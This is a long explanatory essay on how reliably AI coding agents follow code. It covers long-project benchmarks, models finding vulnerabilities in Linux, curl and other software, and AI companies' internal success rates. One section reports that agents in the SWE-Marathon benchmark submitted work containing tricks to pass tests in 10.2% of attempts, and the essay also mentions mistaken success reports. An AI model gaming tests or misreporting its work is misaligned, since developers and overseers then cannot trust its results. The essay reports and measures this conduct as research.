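Agents lose the most points on the new feature itself, before tests of earlier features are counted. They usually get the main functions right but fail on error handling or edge cases, which the request doesn't always spell out. The remaining loss comes from tests of earlier features. About half of GPT-5.5's fully correct additions are in programs that fail at least one of these tests, though the agent didn't necessarily break the earlier feature, which may never have worked.

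Orlanski and colleagues measured the quality of the code in two ways. Verbosity is the share of lines that either duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Structural erosion is the extent to which complexity builds up in a few overloaded functions. To calculate it, they give each function a weight:

weight = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of the total weight that belongs to functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one large function, with 100 lines and a complexity of 20, and ten small ones, each with 25 lines and a complexity of 4. The large function weighs 200 and the small ones weigh 20 each, so erosion is 200/400, or 50%. If the agent adds the next feature to the large function, raising its complexity to 30 and its length to 144 lines, its weight rises to 360 and erosion rises to 64%.

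Erosion increased during 77% of the agents' attempts, and verbosity increased during 75.5%. In one attempt, the main function written by Claude Opus 4.7 grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight requests, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. The function handled seven command-line options with seven nearly identical pairs of branches, when one shared function would have been enough.

For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 Python projects on GitHub, from small hobby projects to major frameworks.

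| | Agents' programs | Human-maintained projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Share in which erosion rose over time | 77% | 53% |

The averages hardly differed between obscure and famous projects, so the gap doesn't depend on choosing well-kept code. But the agents were writing command-line tools and services from scratch, while most of the human code had been revised for years. The researchers also report that erosion grows about five times as fast in agents' code. This ratio is less convincing than the averages because it compares one request to an agent with one recorded change in a human project, which can be as small as a corrected line.

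There is little evidence that poor design caused the failures on later requests. Erosion had almost no correlation with success on the next request (−0.02) and only a weak one with its cost (0.17). The number of lines of code correlated more strongly with both (−0.21 and 0.50). Instructions to avoid bloated code cut GPT-5.5's average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of requests after which its program passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. With such instructions, the code started out cleaner, but in most cases its quality still declined. Poor design could still matter in projects longer than eight requests, or when a person has to take over the code.

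### Very long tasks and limited context

Agents also score low when each task is a single large request rather than a chain of them. In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) set 20 separate tasks, such as writing a C compiler or rebuilding Kubernetes, a large system for managing servers, in another programming language. They estimate that an expert would need between 40 and 400 hours for each task, while the agents had 2 to 10. They tested 13 combinations of model and harness, using nine models (Claude Opus 4.8 and 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.1 and MiniMax M2.7). The best combination succeeded in fewer than 30% of attempts.

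Attempts used 27.2 million tokens on average, with a median of 7.6 million and a maximum of 877 million. The models' own output made up only about 0.5% of the total, because harnesses resend the conversation so far with each call. On the same task, the attempts that used the most tokens succeeded slightly less often than those that used the least.

When a conversation outgrows the context window, some harnesses replace the older part with a summary. In one harness, none of the 71 attempts with a summary succeeded, compared with 8.9% of those without. But an agent that is stuck also produces a long conversation, so the summaries may not have caused the failures. Jin and colleagues provide better evidence because they compare full conversations with summaries on the same bugs. With the agent's own earlier fixes in place, success on the third bug was 27.7% with the full conversation and 20.6%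 with summaries. However, their harness began summarising at 50,000 tokens, although several of the models could take in a million. The result therefore tells us more about the risk of using summaries than about how much these models can hold in context.

Desai and colleagues also sorted 526 failures by cause, excluding tasks about cloning commercial products. The code didn't work in 42% of the failures, and the agent ran out of time in 31%, gave up too early in 8%, and checked its work poorly in 4%. Time limits mattered more here than in Multi-step SWE, perhaps because nobody told these agents how long they had. Almost all of the failures (99.6%) also showed signs of inadequate testing, so that label doesn't help explain any particular failure.

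The remaining 15% involved cheating. In 10.2% of all 1,300 attempts, the agent submitted work containing a clear trick to get past the tests. The rate ranged from 0.5% with Claude Opus 4.7 to 26% with GPT-5.5. The benchmark's defences caught every trick the researchers identified, but the researchers can't count tricks that left no trace. Unlike the mistaken reports in Multi-step SWE, this kind of false success wouldn't be prevented by more careful testing by the agent.

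### No people on the same chains

None of these four studies had people do the same work as the models. The hours in SWE-Marathon are estimates, and the human projects in SlopCodeBench did not follow a common list of requests. ChainSWE includes human fixes for every bug, but the researchers kept only chains in which those fixes pass all the tests, so the developers automatically score 100%.

An 18.5% solve rate therefore doesn't show that agents are worse at long projects than good programmers. Nobody could write a 37,000-line interpreter by hand in the few hours that Multi-step SWE allows for a step. Given months, a good team might well write one, but it would probably also submit some versions with faults that a hidden test would catch. Programmers on real projects find many such faults only when users report them, and the agents received no such reports.

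A fair comparison would give experienced programmers the same requests in the same order, have them build on their own code, and allow them enough time to work at human speed. SlopCodeBench would be the easiest place to start, because some of its problems have only three requests. Until someone does this, researchers can use the chains to rank models and see which kinds of mistakes they make, but not to measure how far any model is from the best human.

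## Finding faults in code that experts have reviewed

Searches for faults in well-known programs, unlike the studies of long projects, allow a comparison between models and people. Expert programmers have spent decades checking widely used open-source software such as the Linux kernel, the Firefox browser and curl, a tool that transfers data over the internet. A model that finds a fault in this software has found something they all missed. Such a finding is the closest evidence available to a comparison with the best human.

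These faults often survive because no single line looks wrong. The error appears only when execution passes through several functions or files, or when two parts of the program act in a particular order. Automated tests can miss them too. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old fault in FFmpeg, which encodes and decodes video, on a line that testing tools had run five million times. Presumably none of those runs reached the line with the program in the state that triggers the fault.

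A fault can go unnoticed for years because nobody looked hard for it. Perhaps no expert ever read that line of FFmpeg with this kind of mistake in mind.

### A user record shared by two connections

In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, the security researcher Sean Heelan describes a case from May 2025 in enough detail to follow the reasoning. (The number is the fault's entry in a public register of vulnerabilities, which are faults an attacker could exploit.) Heelan was studying ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. He had already found one vulnerability by hand, and he used it to test OpenAI's o3.

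The fault was a use-after-free, in which a program frees a piece of memory and later uses it as if it still held the old data. When a client that is already logged in starts to log in again, ksmbd frees its record of the user. This is safe only if the login code then creates a new record or nothing uses the old one. To find the fault, a reader must work out how a session gets into this state, find a path through the login code that doesn't replace the record, and notice that other code can still reach the freed record. The path involves about 3,300 lines. Heelan thought he could explain it to a colleague in ten minutes, so the hard part is probably picking out this path from all the others.

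Heelan put the 3,300 lines in a prompt, told o3 to look for use-after-free faults, and asked it to report no fault rather than a false one. The model had no tools, so it had to trace the code in its own text. It found the fault in 8 of 100 runs. Heelan also counts 66 runs that reported no fault and 28 false reports. With the 8 successful runs, that makes 102, so one figure may be slightly off. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found the fault in 3 of 100 runs, and its predecessor found it in none.

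Heelan then gave o3 about 12,000 lines of code, covering every command that ksmbd accepts, and it found the known fault in only one of 100 runs. He doesn't count the false reports for this test but puts the signal-to-noise ratio at about 1 to 50. The smaller test produced 3.5 false reports for every true one, though the two ratios may not count the same things.

Among the reports from the larger test was a fault that Heelan hadn't known about. It involves two connections that share one session.

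| Step | Connection 1 | Connection 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | is logged in | joins the same session |
| 2 | | starts a request that needs the user record |
| 3 | asks to log off | is still working |
| 4 | waits for its own requests to end, then frees the user record | is still working |
| 5 | | uses the freed record |

The logoff code waits for unfinished requests on its own connection before it frees anything, but it doesn't wait for requests on a second connection. The wait makes the code look safe, and a reader can see the mistake only by following both connections at once.

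The report also revealed a weakness in Heelan's proposed fix for the first fault, which was to clear the pointer to the user record right after freeing it. The logoff code already does this, but the other connection can still use the record after it is freed and before the pointer is cleared. When Heelan reread o3's reports on the first fault, he found that some made the same mistake and others noticed the problem. In theory, he would have written a better fix with o3's help, although he doubted that he would have read so many mostly false reports carefully enough to spot the problem.

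Several generations of models have followed o3, so its success rate is out of date. Models also search far more code now. A year after Heelan's test, a scan with Mythos Preview covered all 178,000 lines of curl's main source code.

### One success in a hundred can be enough

If a single run finds a fault with probability q, and the runs are independent, then at least one of n runs finds it with probability

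1 − (1 − q)^n.

o3 found the known fault in 8 of 100 runs. At that rate, 36 runs would give a 95% chance of finding it at least once. At a rate of 1 in 100, it would take 299 runs. But a model that traces each step with 99% accuracy has only a 5% chance of tracing 299 steps without an error. A model could therefore be very good at finding faults and still be unable to follow a long path reliably.

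Running a model over the same code many times is affordable. Anthropic put the cost of about a thousand runs over OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, at under $20,000. The runs turned up a 27-year-old fault and several dozen other findings. The run that found the old fault cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

As with voting, more runs don't help if the model makes the same mistake every time. Someone also has to pick out the true reports, which in Heelan's first test meant reading 36 reports to find the eight true ones.

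Current agents can do much of this sorting themselves by writing an input that should trigger the fault and running the program on it. If nothing goes wrong, the agent can drop the report, and the people who maintain the project never see the model's misreading of the code. The accuracy of published reports therefore depends on both the model and this filtering, so it is an upper estimate of how often the model's first reading was right.

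### A contest with planted faults

Nobody knows how many faults a real program contains, so we can't tell how many a search missed. DARPA, the US military's research agency, avoided this problem in its AI Cyber Challenge by planting faults in real C and Java projects. The competing systems had to find and repair the faults. *SoK* (2026), an academic analysis of the contest, describes the systems as fully autonomous.

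In the August 2025 final, seven systems searched 54 million lines of code. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* reports that together they found 54 of 70 planted faults (77%) and repaired 43 (61%), at about $152 per successful task. The runner-up, Trail of Bits, says its system found 28 vulnerabilities with 90% accuracy, using only models without built-in reasoning.

According to DARPA, the systems also found 18 real faults that nobody had planted, one of which the project's maintainers had found and repaired in the meantime. Only these 18 are evidence about code that had passed expert review. The planted faults had not been through that review, so they may have been easier to find. The systems also combined language models with other techniques, and the contest predates today's best models, so the 23% of planted faults they missed does not show how many the best current model would miss.

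### From single finds to thousands

In 2024, Google's agent Big Sleep found a previously unknown fault in SQLite, a widely used database engine. ITPro quotes Google as saying it believes this was the first public case of an AI agent finding an exploitable memory fault in widely used software.

A second SQLite fault, in 2025, makes a better comparison with experts because specialists were already looking for it. Google's threat analysts had seen signs that attackers were preparing to use a fault, but couldn't identify it. Techzine reports that Big Sleep identified it, and that it had been missed by years of automated tests and manual inspection. But the account comes from Google, and people who track attackers aren't necessarily the best at reading database code.

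The numbers then grew quickly. iTnews' *Google publishes 20 new vulnerabilities found by its Big Sleep AI* reports that Google listed 20 more faults in August 2025. In early 2026, Google built a harness around its Gemini model for the Chrome browser, and Security Affairs reports 1,072 repairs in *Google AI Supercharges Chrome Security, Fixing 1,072 Bugs*. The repairs are good evidence that the bugs were real, but the counts don't include the false reports Google's engineers had to reject.

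Anthropic publishes more of the intermediate figures. The May column of the table comes from eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags*, and the November column comes from Anthropic's public dashboard (2026). The dashboard covers findings by Mythos Preview and other Claude models in open-source software.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities | 23,019 | 37,966 |
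| Confirmed as real by reviewers | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Repaired by maintainers | 97 | 629 |

By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and judged 94.2% of them real. That figure includes duplicates and faults that maintainers are unlikely to fix, such as those in code the program rarely reaches. The rate may be lower among the 31,590 findings the firms haven't reviewed, because Anthropic gives priority to those rated most serious. More than 3,200 of the reports went to maintainers without an outside check.

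Models seem to be worse at judging how serious a fault is than at judging whether it is real. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that reviewers examined 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical in severity. The reviewers judged 90.6% of the findings to be real, but only 62.4% to be that serious.

A repair is stronger evidence of a fault than a reviewer's verdict, because the people who know the code best have accepted that something was wrong. Mozilla repaired 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox after testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Across the open-source projects, maintainers had repaired only 12% of the reported faults by November. They had replied to 3,635 reports, but did not necessarily agree with them.

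In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier objected to the low number of repairs. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) finds something "fishy" in the data and criticises Anthropic for withholding the details. The share of repaired faults has since doubled from 6%, and Anthropic now publishes details of each fault after a set period. Some maintainers have also asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly, which is an innocent explanation for part of the backlog.

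The only direct comparison with human testers in these accounts is second-hand. Anthropic says that Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, used Mythos Preview to find 2,000 bugs in its own systems, and that Cloudflare's team considers the model's rate of false reports better than that of human testers.

### What curl's maintainers made of the reports

Daniel Stenberg, who has led the curl project for nearly thirty years, provides the most useful independent record. In a May 2025 post quoted by Willison (2025), he complained that he hadn't yet seen one valid security report made with AI help. That July, in *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg (2025) estimated that about 20% of the year's submissions were "AI slop", his term for worthless machine-written reports. Only about 5% of all submissions had described a real vulnerability. At the start of February 2026,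 the project stopped paying rewards for reports.

Stenberg was already getting good results from AI tools that the curl project had chosen to use. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) reports on a talk in which Stenberg complained about the slop but acknowledged that AI tools sometimes find flaws others have missed. Over eight to ten months, AI tools including OpenAI's Codex Security led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl.

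The reports from outsiders changed in March 2026. Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that the low-quality AI reports had stopped, that reports were arriving twice as fast as in 2025, and that 15% to 16% described real vulnerabilities. That share was at least as high as in 2024, before AI reports became common, so most of the reports people wrote then were also wrong or described something harmless. Maintainers of more than twenty other projects, including the Linux kernel, Firefox and Python, told him they saw the same trend.

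In May, curl received the results of a Mythos Preview scan, which listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*, says that his team spent hours on them and accepted one, of low severity. Three of the others described documented behaviour, and the fourth was an ordinary bug. The scan also listed about twenty other bugs, almost all of them real. Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos was much better than earlier tools and called the excitement about it "primarily marketing". He also pointed out that curl had already used those tools to remove the easier faults, which puts Mythos at a disadvantage in the comparison.

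A security engineer from Trail of Bits then spent a week in June working on curl in cooperation with OpenAI, presumably using its models. *Daniel's week* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the work turned up 22 issues, one of which the project was treating as a vulnerability at the time.

Luna Tong at Anthropic made the most serious find in September, using the company's OSS-Scanner, a service that searches open-source projects. It was another use-after-free, and Stenberg calls it one of the worst vulnerabilities in curl in a long time in *curl on OSS-Scanner* and related posts. If a server broke off an upload in a certain way, curl ended the transfer but kept a pointer to the transfer's record. The application then freed the record, and curl used it again while cleaning up. As in the ksmbd case, each step looks reasonable on its own, and the fault is visible only when someone follows the whole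 order of events.

In November the same service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. The maintainers sorted them as follows.

| Maintainers' verdict | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| vulnerability | 5 | 11% |
| ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The last report had the problem backwards, and its proposed change would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

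Counted as vulnerabilities, 11% of the reports were right, while 91% described a real problem in the code. The second figure is close to the 94.2% on Anthropic's dashboard, which also counts real faults that maintainers don't consider worth repairing. Much of the disagreement about the quality of machine-written reports probably comes from this difference. (curl's maintainers had also recently raised their standard for what counts as a vulnerability.)

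The lower figure matters more to maintainers. Stenberg describes a team close to its limits, and many reports involve combinations of settings that no real application would use. The higher figure is a better guide to how well a model follows code, because an unlikely path to a harmless bug can be just as hard to trace as a path to a dangerous one.

Neither figure measures how many faults a search misses, but curl's later history gives some indication. In June the project repaired 18 vulnerabilities in one release, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*. The Mythos scan in May had led to only one of these repairs. Curl made no other release in between, so the rest were presumably in the code that Mythos had scanned. Repeated scans might have found more of them, and nobody has reported how many a single run usually finds. By November, 81 vulnerabilities had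 been confirmed in curl during 2026. A model that could reliably follow every relevant path would have found them in one search, but people using various AI tools needed most of a year and were still finding more.

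## What AI companies report about agents in their own work

The maintainers of curl judge reports about one suspected fault at a time, while employees at AI companies give agents a much wider range of work every day. Some of these companies have begun to publish how often the agents succeed. Their records cover conditions that benchmarks mostly leave out, such as an employee typing one vague sentence, assuming the agent knows the project, and changing their mind halfway through.

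The records are also easier to distort than benchmark scores. The companies sell the agents they are grading, and they often use their own models as graders. Employees choose what to delegate, so success rates cover only the tasks they thought worth handing over, which may differ a lot from the rest of their work.

### How OpenAI counts a success

OpenAI published its first detailed figures in September 2026, covering January to July. The tasks came from its researchers' sessions with coding agents. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. The task lengths are estimates of how long a human would need. An "agentic classifier", presumably a model that can look for evidence before it decides, judged whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome remained uncertain, and its trend chart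 also omits points based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

Leaving out uncertain outcomes can change a success rate considerably. If the classifier finds 40 successes, 40 failures and 20 unclear cases, the published rate is 50%, but the true rate could be from 40% to 60%. The unclear cases probably include much of the work that is hard to check, where agents may well do worse.

In the September report, a task could also count as a success if a person had helped the agent. Over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one intervention. In its November update, OpenAI instead highlights how often agents finish the work on their own.

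| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The update also covers later months, breaks success down by kind of work, and adds accounts of what people still contribute. Naam says in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that OpenAI changed its method between the two reports, so it would be unwise to combine their figures into one trend.

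In September, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", defined as a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An unaided success rate of 35% on tasks of a day or less is consistent with that claim only if "can" means "can sometimes" or "can when a person steps in".

Unaided success isn't a perfect measure either. A researcher may interrupt an agent that was doing fine because they have thought of a better approach or because a quick answer will save it time. A human colleague would ask questions too. But the classifier may miss errors that the researcher would have found. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that assignments that seem finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of work to correct.

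Such mistakes become harder to notice as each person supervises more agents. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers had at least four agents running at once during their busiest periods, and more than a tenth had at least 16. Agents worked about 46 hours per researcher per day, up from about four in May, and nobody can read that much work closely in a day.

### Good at watching, worse at building

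The success rate depends heavily on the kind of work. The table combines figures from OpenAI and TechRadar with two from a Russian news article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some rows cover broad categories and others cover particular tasks, so they may overlap.

| Kind of work | Unaided success |
|---|---|
| monitoring the training of a model | 79% |
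| answering technical questions | 72% |
| communication | 69% |
| analysis | 58% |
| building research infrastructure | 43% |
| launching training runs | 35% |
| building environments in which models train or take tests | 29% |
| writing code that runs finished models for users | 25% |

Monitoring can take a person hours, but much of that time goes into waiting and rechecking the same few measurements, so a long monitoring task may involve few steps that depend on each other. Agents do worst at code that runs finished models. This code has to be fast and fit into a large existing system, and a single mistake can spoil the result, which makes it closer to the long code paths of the earlier tests. But the rates alone don't show that code paths are the reason, because requests for such code may also be longer or vaguer.

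Some evidence of agents' skill at technical questions doesn't depend on a model's grading. In September, OpenAI reported that posts had declined in one of the main internal channels where researchers ask other teams for technical support, and that it knew of no other human-run channel that the questions had moved to. Attendance also fell at several teams' office hours for troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers presumably wouldn't have asked colleagues less often if the agents' answers were usually useless.

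Differences in success rates between kinds of work also make the overall trend harder to interpret. Suppose an agent succeeds at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of coding tasks, and never improves at either. If monitoring grows from 10% of its tasks to 40%, its overall success rate still rises from 30% to 47%.

Something like this may have happened at OpenAI. Between January and August, agents produced more output in every category of research work, notably in technical help and monitoring, the top two categories in the table. OpenAI warns that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the improvement since March. But researchers also began to delegate longer and more demanding tasks, which would lower the success rate, so the changes in delegation could have raised or lowered it overall. OpenAI could measure their effect by giving each new model the same set of past requests.

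Measurements of speed have a similar problem. In a survey of how people use AI at work, METR (2026) points out that people may take on extra tasks that weren't worth doing before, because AI does them quickly. The time saved on those tasks then overstates what the company gains.

### Who decides what to do

OpenAI also asked its researchers where the central ideas behind two recent models had come from. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial* (2026) summarises their answers. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the researchers who worked on the first stage of training credited people with every central idea and said that models had helped carry them out. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said the main idea was their own but began to work well only after Codex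 suggested a change. Researchers who worked on later training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas behind both models.

These accounts suggest that people still do most of the highest-level planning, while agents carry out more and more of the plan. In September, very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. People may remember their own contribution better than a machine's, but that kind of bias would apply to both models, so it doesn't explain the difference between them as easily.

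In another poll, 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers said they would rather work with the latest internal model than with a mid-career human engineer who had a model from 2024. The poll is one of the few direct comparisons with a person, though it measures usefulness rather than reliability. An agent that fails half the time can still be more useful if it answers within minutes and several copies can work at once. The researchers were also judging their own employer's product.

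### Nine minutes, sixteen minutes or several hours

Google published a chart much like OpenAI's when it released its Gemini 4 Argon model, but the chart covers only one period. Naam estimates from it that agents at Google succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take people about nine minutes. For agents at OpenAI, he estimates that the same success rate corresponds to tasks of about 16 minutes, after raising the reported success rates to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for faulty tools.

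Naam compares these figures with an estimate based on benchmarks. Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into an index of general capability. Among the models METR has tested, the time horizon at 80% success doubled with roughly every five points on this index. Extending that relationship to newer models gives a horizon of about nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times Naam's figure, and about six hours for Google, 41 times his figure. He concludes that such charts badly mislead people about what agents can do in real work.

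The four success rates that OpenAI published for March and October allow a rough check. The calculation places the two groups of tasks at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric mean of each range's endpoints, and fits METR's type of curve to the success rates.

| Success rate | Task length, March | Task length, October |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 h 13 min |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

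The 80% result for October matches Naam's partly by luck, since this calculation doesn't account for bad requests. It also extends the curve to tasks a tenth as long as those in the shorter group. If agents had completed 33% of the longer tasks instead of 35%, the result would be 24 minutes, and at 37% it would be just under ten minutes.

The length of task that agents complete with 50% success grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months. The length at 80% success hardly grew. Naam likewise finds that from June to October, OpenAI's figure at 80% grew far more slowly than benchmark-based forecasts predicted. Whether agents appear to be improving quickly at real work or to have almost stalled therefore depends on which success rate is used.

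This pattern would appear if an agent couldn't complete some requests however short they were, as might be true of Claude Opus 4.5 on METR's tasks. Some of these requests may involve kinds of work it hasn't mastered, and others may be impossible for anyone because the instructions are wrong or a necessary file is missing. Naam's adjustment is meant to remove the impossible requests, and a figure at 80% depends heavily on how many of them there are.

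#### How much of the gap is real?

Part of the gap between the benchmarks and the companies' reports comes from how each measures human time. METR mostly times people who are new to a task, while OpenAI's estimates may assume a researcher who knows the system. Naam accepts that this difference could account for a factor of up to ten but argues that the gap is larger. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, though their comparison covered few tasks. Dividing the 33-fold gap by those factors leaves a gap of only about two to seven times.

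The benchmark side of the comparison is also partly a projection. METR's chart gives Mythos Preview a horizon of about four hours at 80% success, which is 15 times Naam's figure for OpenAI. Familiarity with the code could explain a factor of 15. Newer models would probably have a longer horizon than Mythos Preview, but the factor of 33 depends on how much longer, which the index can only suggest.

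The remaining gap probably reflects differences between the tasks. An agent rebuilding a program in MirrorCode can consult the original whenever it is unsure how the new one should behave. An agent at OpenAI may need to know why a colleague abandoned a similar experiment last month, even though nobody recorded the reason. If the agent fails because it lacks that knowledge, the failure is weak evidence that it follows code badly, but it matters to anyone who hopes to give agents the whole job.

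So Naam has good reason to warn against reading a benchmark horizon as the length of work an employee can safely hand to an agent. His numbers are less useful for comparing agents with people, because neither company's chart includes a new engineer who is given the same one-line requests and forbidden to ask questions. That engineer would fail at some of them too.

### What Anthropic lets outsiders see

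Anthropic hasn't released comparable success rates by task length. It reports that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. According to Infobae, "led" means that the model can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Every measured task had some human involvement. Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to make the ratings.

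Anthropic has also reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. This share covers only accepted code, so it doesn't measure who decided what the code should do or how many earlier versions a person rejected. If an engineer rejects two of a model's attempts and accepts the third, the model has still written 100% of the result.

From 12 August to 29 October, METR examined how much Anthropic's models speed up the company's own research. In conclusions quoted by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. METR attributes most of the acceleration to the use of AI.

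Agents don't have to work alone to speed up progress. If models did half of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, progress would be twice as fast, even if people still made every important decision. Anthropic's staff told METR that the gains came mainly from AI assistance rather than fully autonomous contributions, although METR saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

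Infobae notes that METR's estimate may exaggerate the real improvement in agents, because the index behind it covers tasks that are easy to check. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause, but other kinds of spending could still be.

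Employees' own estimates are far higher. In informal Slack polls, those using the company's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and a faster individual doesn't make the whole company equally faster. In its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey for its sample size, its coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them.

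Outsiders can't check much of METR's reasoning either. METR conducted about 15 interviews and had access to internal documents on autonomous research contributions. It wrote a report of around 100 pages, and Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the removal in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He also wrote that METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

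### Translating a large program

Success rates are a poor guide to how a person and several agents handle one very large job. In an extreme case, one engineer supervised agents as they ported Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The original had 535,496 lines, and the port took 11 days. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and uses it in Claude Code, its coding agent, so it has a stake in both the program and how well AI performs on such work.

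The port covered an average of about 48,700 lines of the original per day. An engineer would have to read more than 100 lines a minute for eight hours straight to get through that much. One person can't have checked the whole translation line by line, so confidence in the result has to come mostly from automatic checks.

Bun was well suited to such checks. Most of its existing tests are JavaScript or TypeScript programs that use Bun from the outside, so the same tests can run on the Zig version and the Rust version. When one fails, it points to a difference that an agent can investigate and repair. Rust's compiler, which turns the source code into a runnable program, adds another check. In ordinary Rust code it rejects many memory errors, including the use-after-free faults that turned up in curl and the Linux kernel. (Programmers can bypass these checks in sections they mark as unsafe.)

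With that much feedback, an agent doesn't have to trace every code path correctly the first time. The tests help much less with behavior that nobody thought to test, because a translation can change it without any test failing. The eleven days spent on the port therefore don't include all the work of replacing the old program, since someone also has to find and fix those changes.

A smaller port gives an idea of how common such differences can be. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes eight projects in a report by OpenAI and academic partners. In one, a team rebuilt STAR in Rust with the help of coding agents. STAR finds where short pieces of genetic sequence, called reads, belong in a genome. The original has more than 20,000 lines of C and C++, and its authors no longer actively maintain it.

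The team gave both versions 10,000 reads from yeast cells and compared several fields of the output, including the location. The two versions agreed on 99.815% of single reads and 99.883% of paired reads. At the single-read rate, a dataset of 30 million reads would contain about 55,000 differences. Some may be harmless, since a read can fit two places in a genome equally well, but others could change a scientific result. Yeast has a small genome, so the rate might be different for human data.

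In another project, Claude Code and Codex moved about 10,000 lines of MHCflurry, a model used in immunology, from one machine-learning library to another, taking turns as developer and reviewer. A reviewing model from a different company may catch mistakes that a second copy of the same model would repeat, but both models can still misunderstand the biology in the same way. Across the eight projects, agents finished well-defined work quickly but couldn't reliably judge whether the result was scientifically correct. Much of the human work moved from writing code to checking it, and checking still requires someone who knows what the program is for.

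## What reliable code following would mean for automating programming

Suppose a model could follow any code path as reliably as the best programmer, almost never losing track of a variable or missing a branch. It could take over some of the checking that agents now leave to people, and it would probably be better at debugging and at changing old software. How much this would add isn't obvious, because an agent can usually run the code instead of working out what it does.

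### When running the code is enough

Suppose an online shop charges some customers twice. If an agent has an order that triggers the fault, it can run the program on that order, print the program state at a few points and see where the second charge appears. The printed values are exact however long the code path is. The model doesn't carry out the steps itself, so its errors can't build up over them as the horizon formula describes.

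When a program runs quickly and the agent has an input that makes it fail, more reliable tracing would add little. This probably explains why training on execution traces made models much better at predicting outputs but no better at fixing bugs. The agent still has to choose what to run and draw the right conclusion, which can be the hard part even for professionals. One Microsoft developer had a debugger and still needed 66 minutes to explain a single error message.

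### Rare states, timing and code that can't run

A run covers only one code path, and the faults that survive testing tend to lie on others. If a program fails on a fraction q of the inputs it meets in use, the chance that it succeeds on n of them picked at random is (1 − q)^n, which falls to 5% when q is about 3/n. So 3,000 clean runs rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about one in 1,000. A service with a million requests a day could still fail 1,000 times a day. To find the remaining faults, someone has to work out from the code which unusual program state would cause trouble, and can then run the program to confirm it.

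Faults that depend on timing are harder to find by testing. If two parts of a program run at the same time and each has 10 steps, the steps can interleave in 184,756 different orders. With 20 steps each, there are about 138 billion. Repeating a test may produce the same few orders every time, so a thousand passes can be weak evidence that the code is correct. The fault that o3 found in the Linux kernel, for example, appeared only if one connection freed the user record while another was still using it. Someone reading the code can ignore nearly all the orders and look for the few steps whose order matters.

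Sometimes the agent can't run the code. The program may control a machine that isn't connected, need customer records the agent isn't allowed to see, or call a function nobody has written yet. A run may also take days, or do something irreversible such as sending payments. Simulators and invented data help, but they depend on someone's assumptions about the real machine or data, which may be wrong in the same place as the code.

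Running a program on every possible input is often impractical. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2^64 possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years.

### Tests and proofs in place of trust

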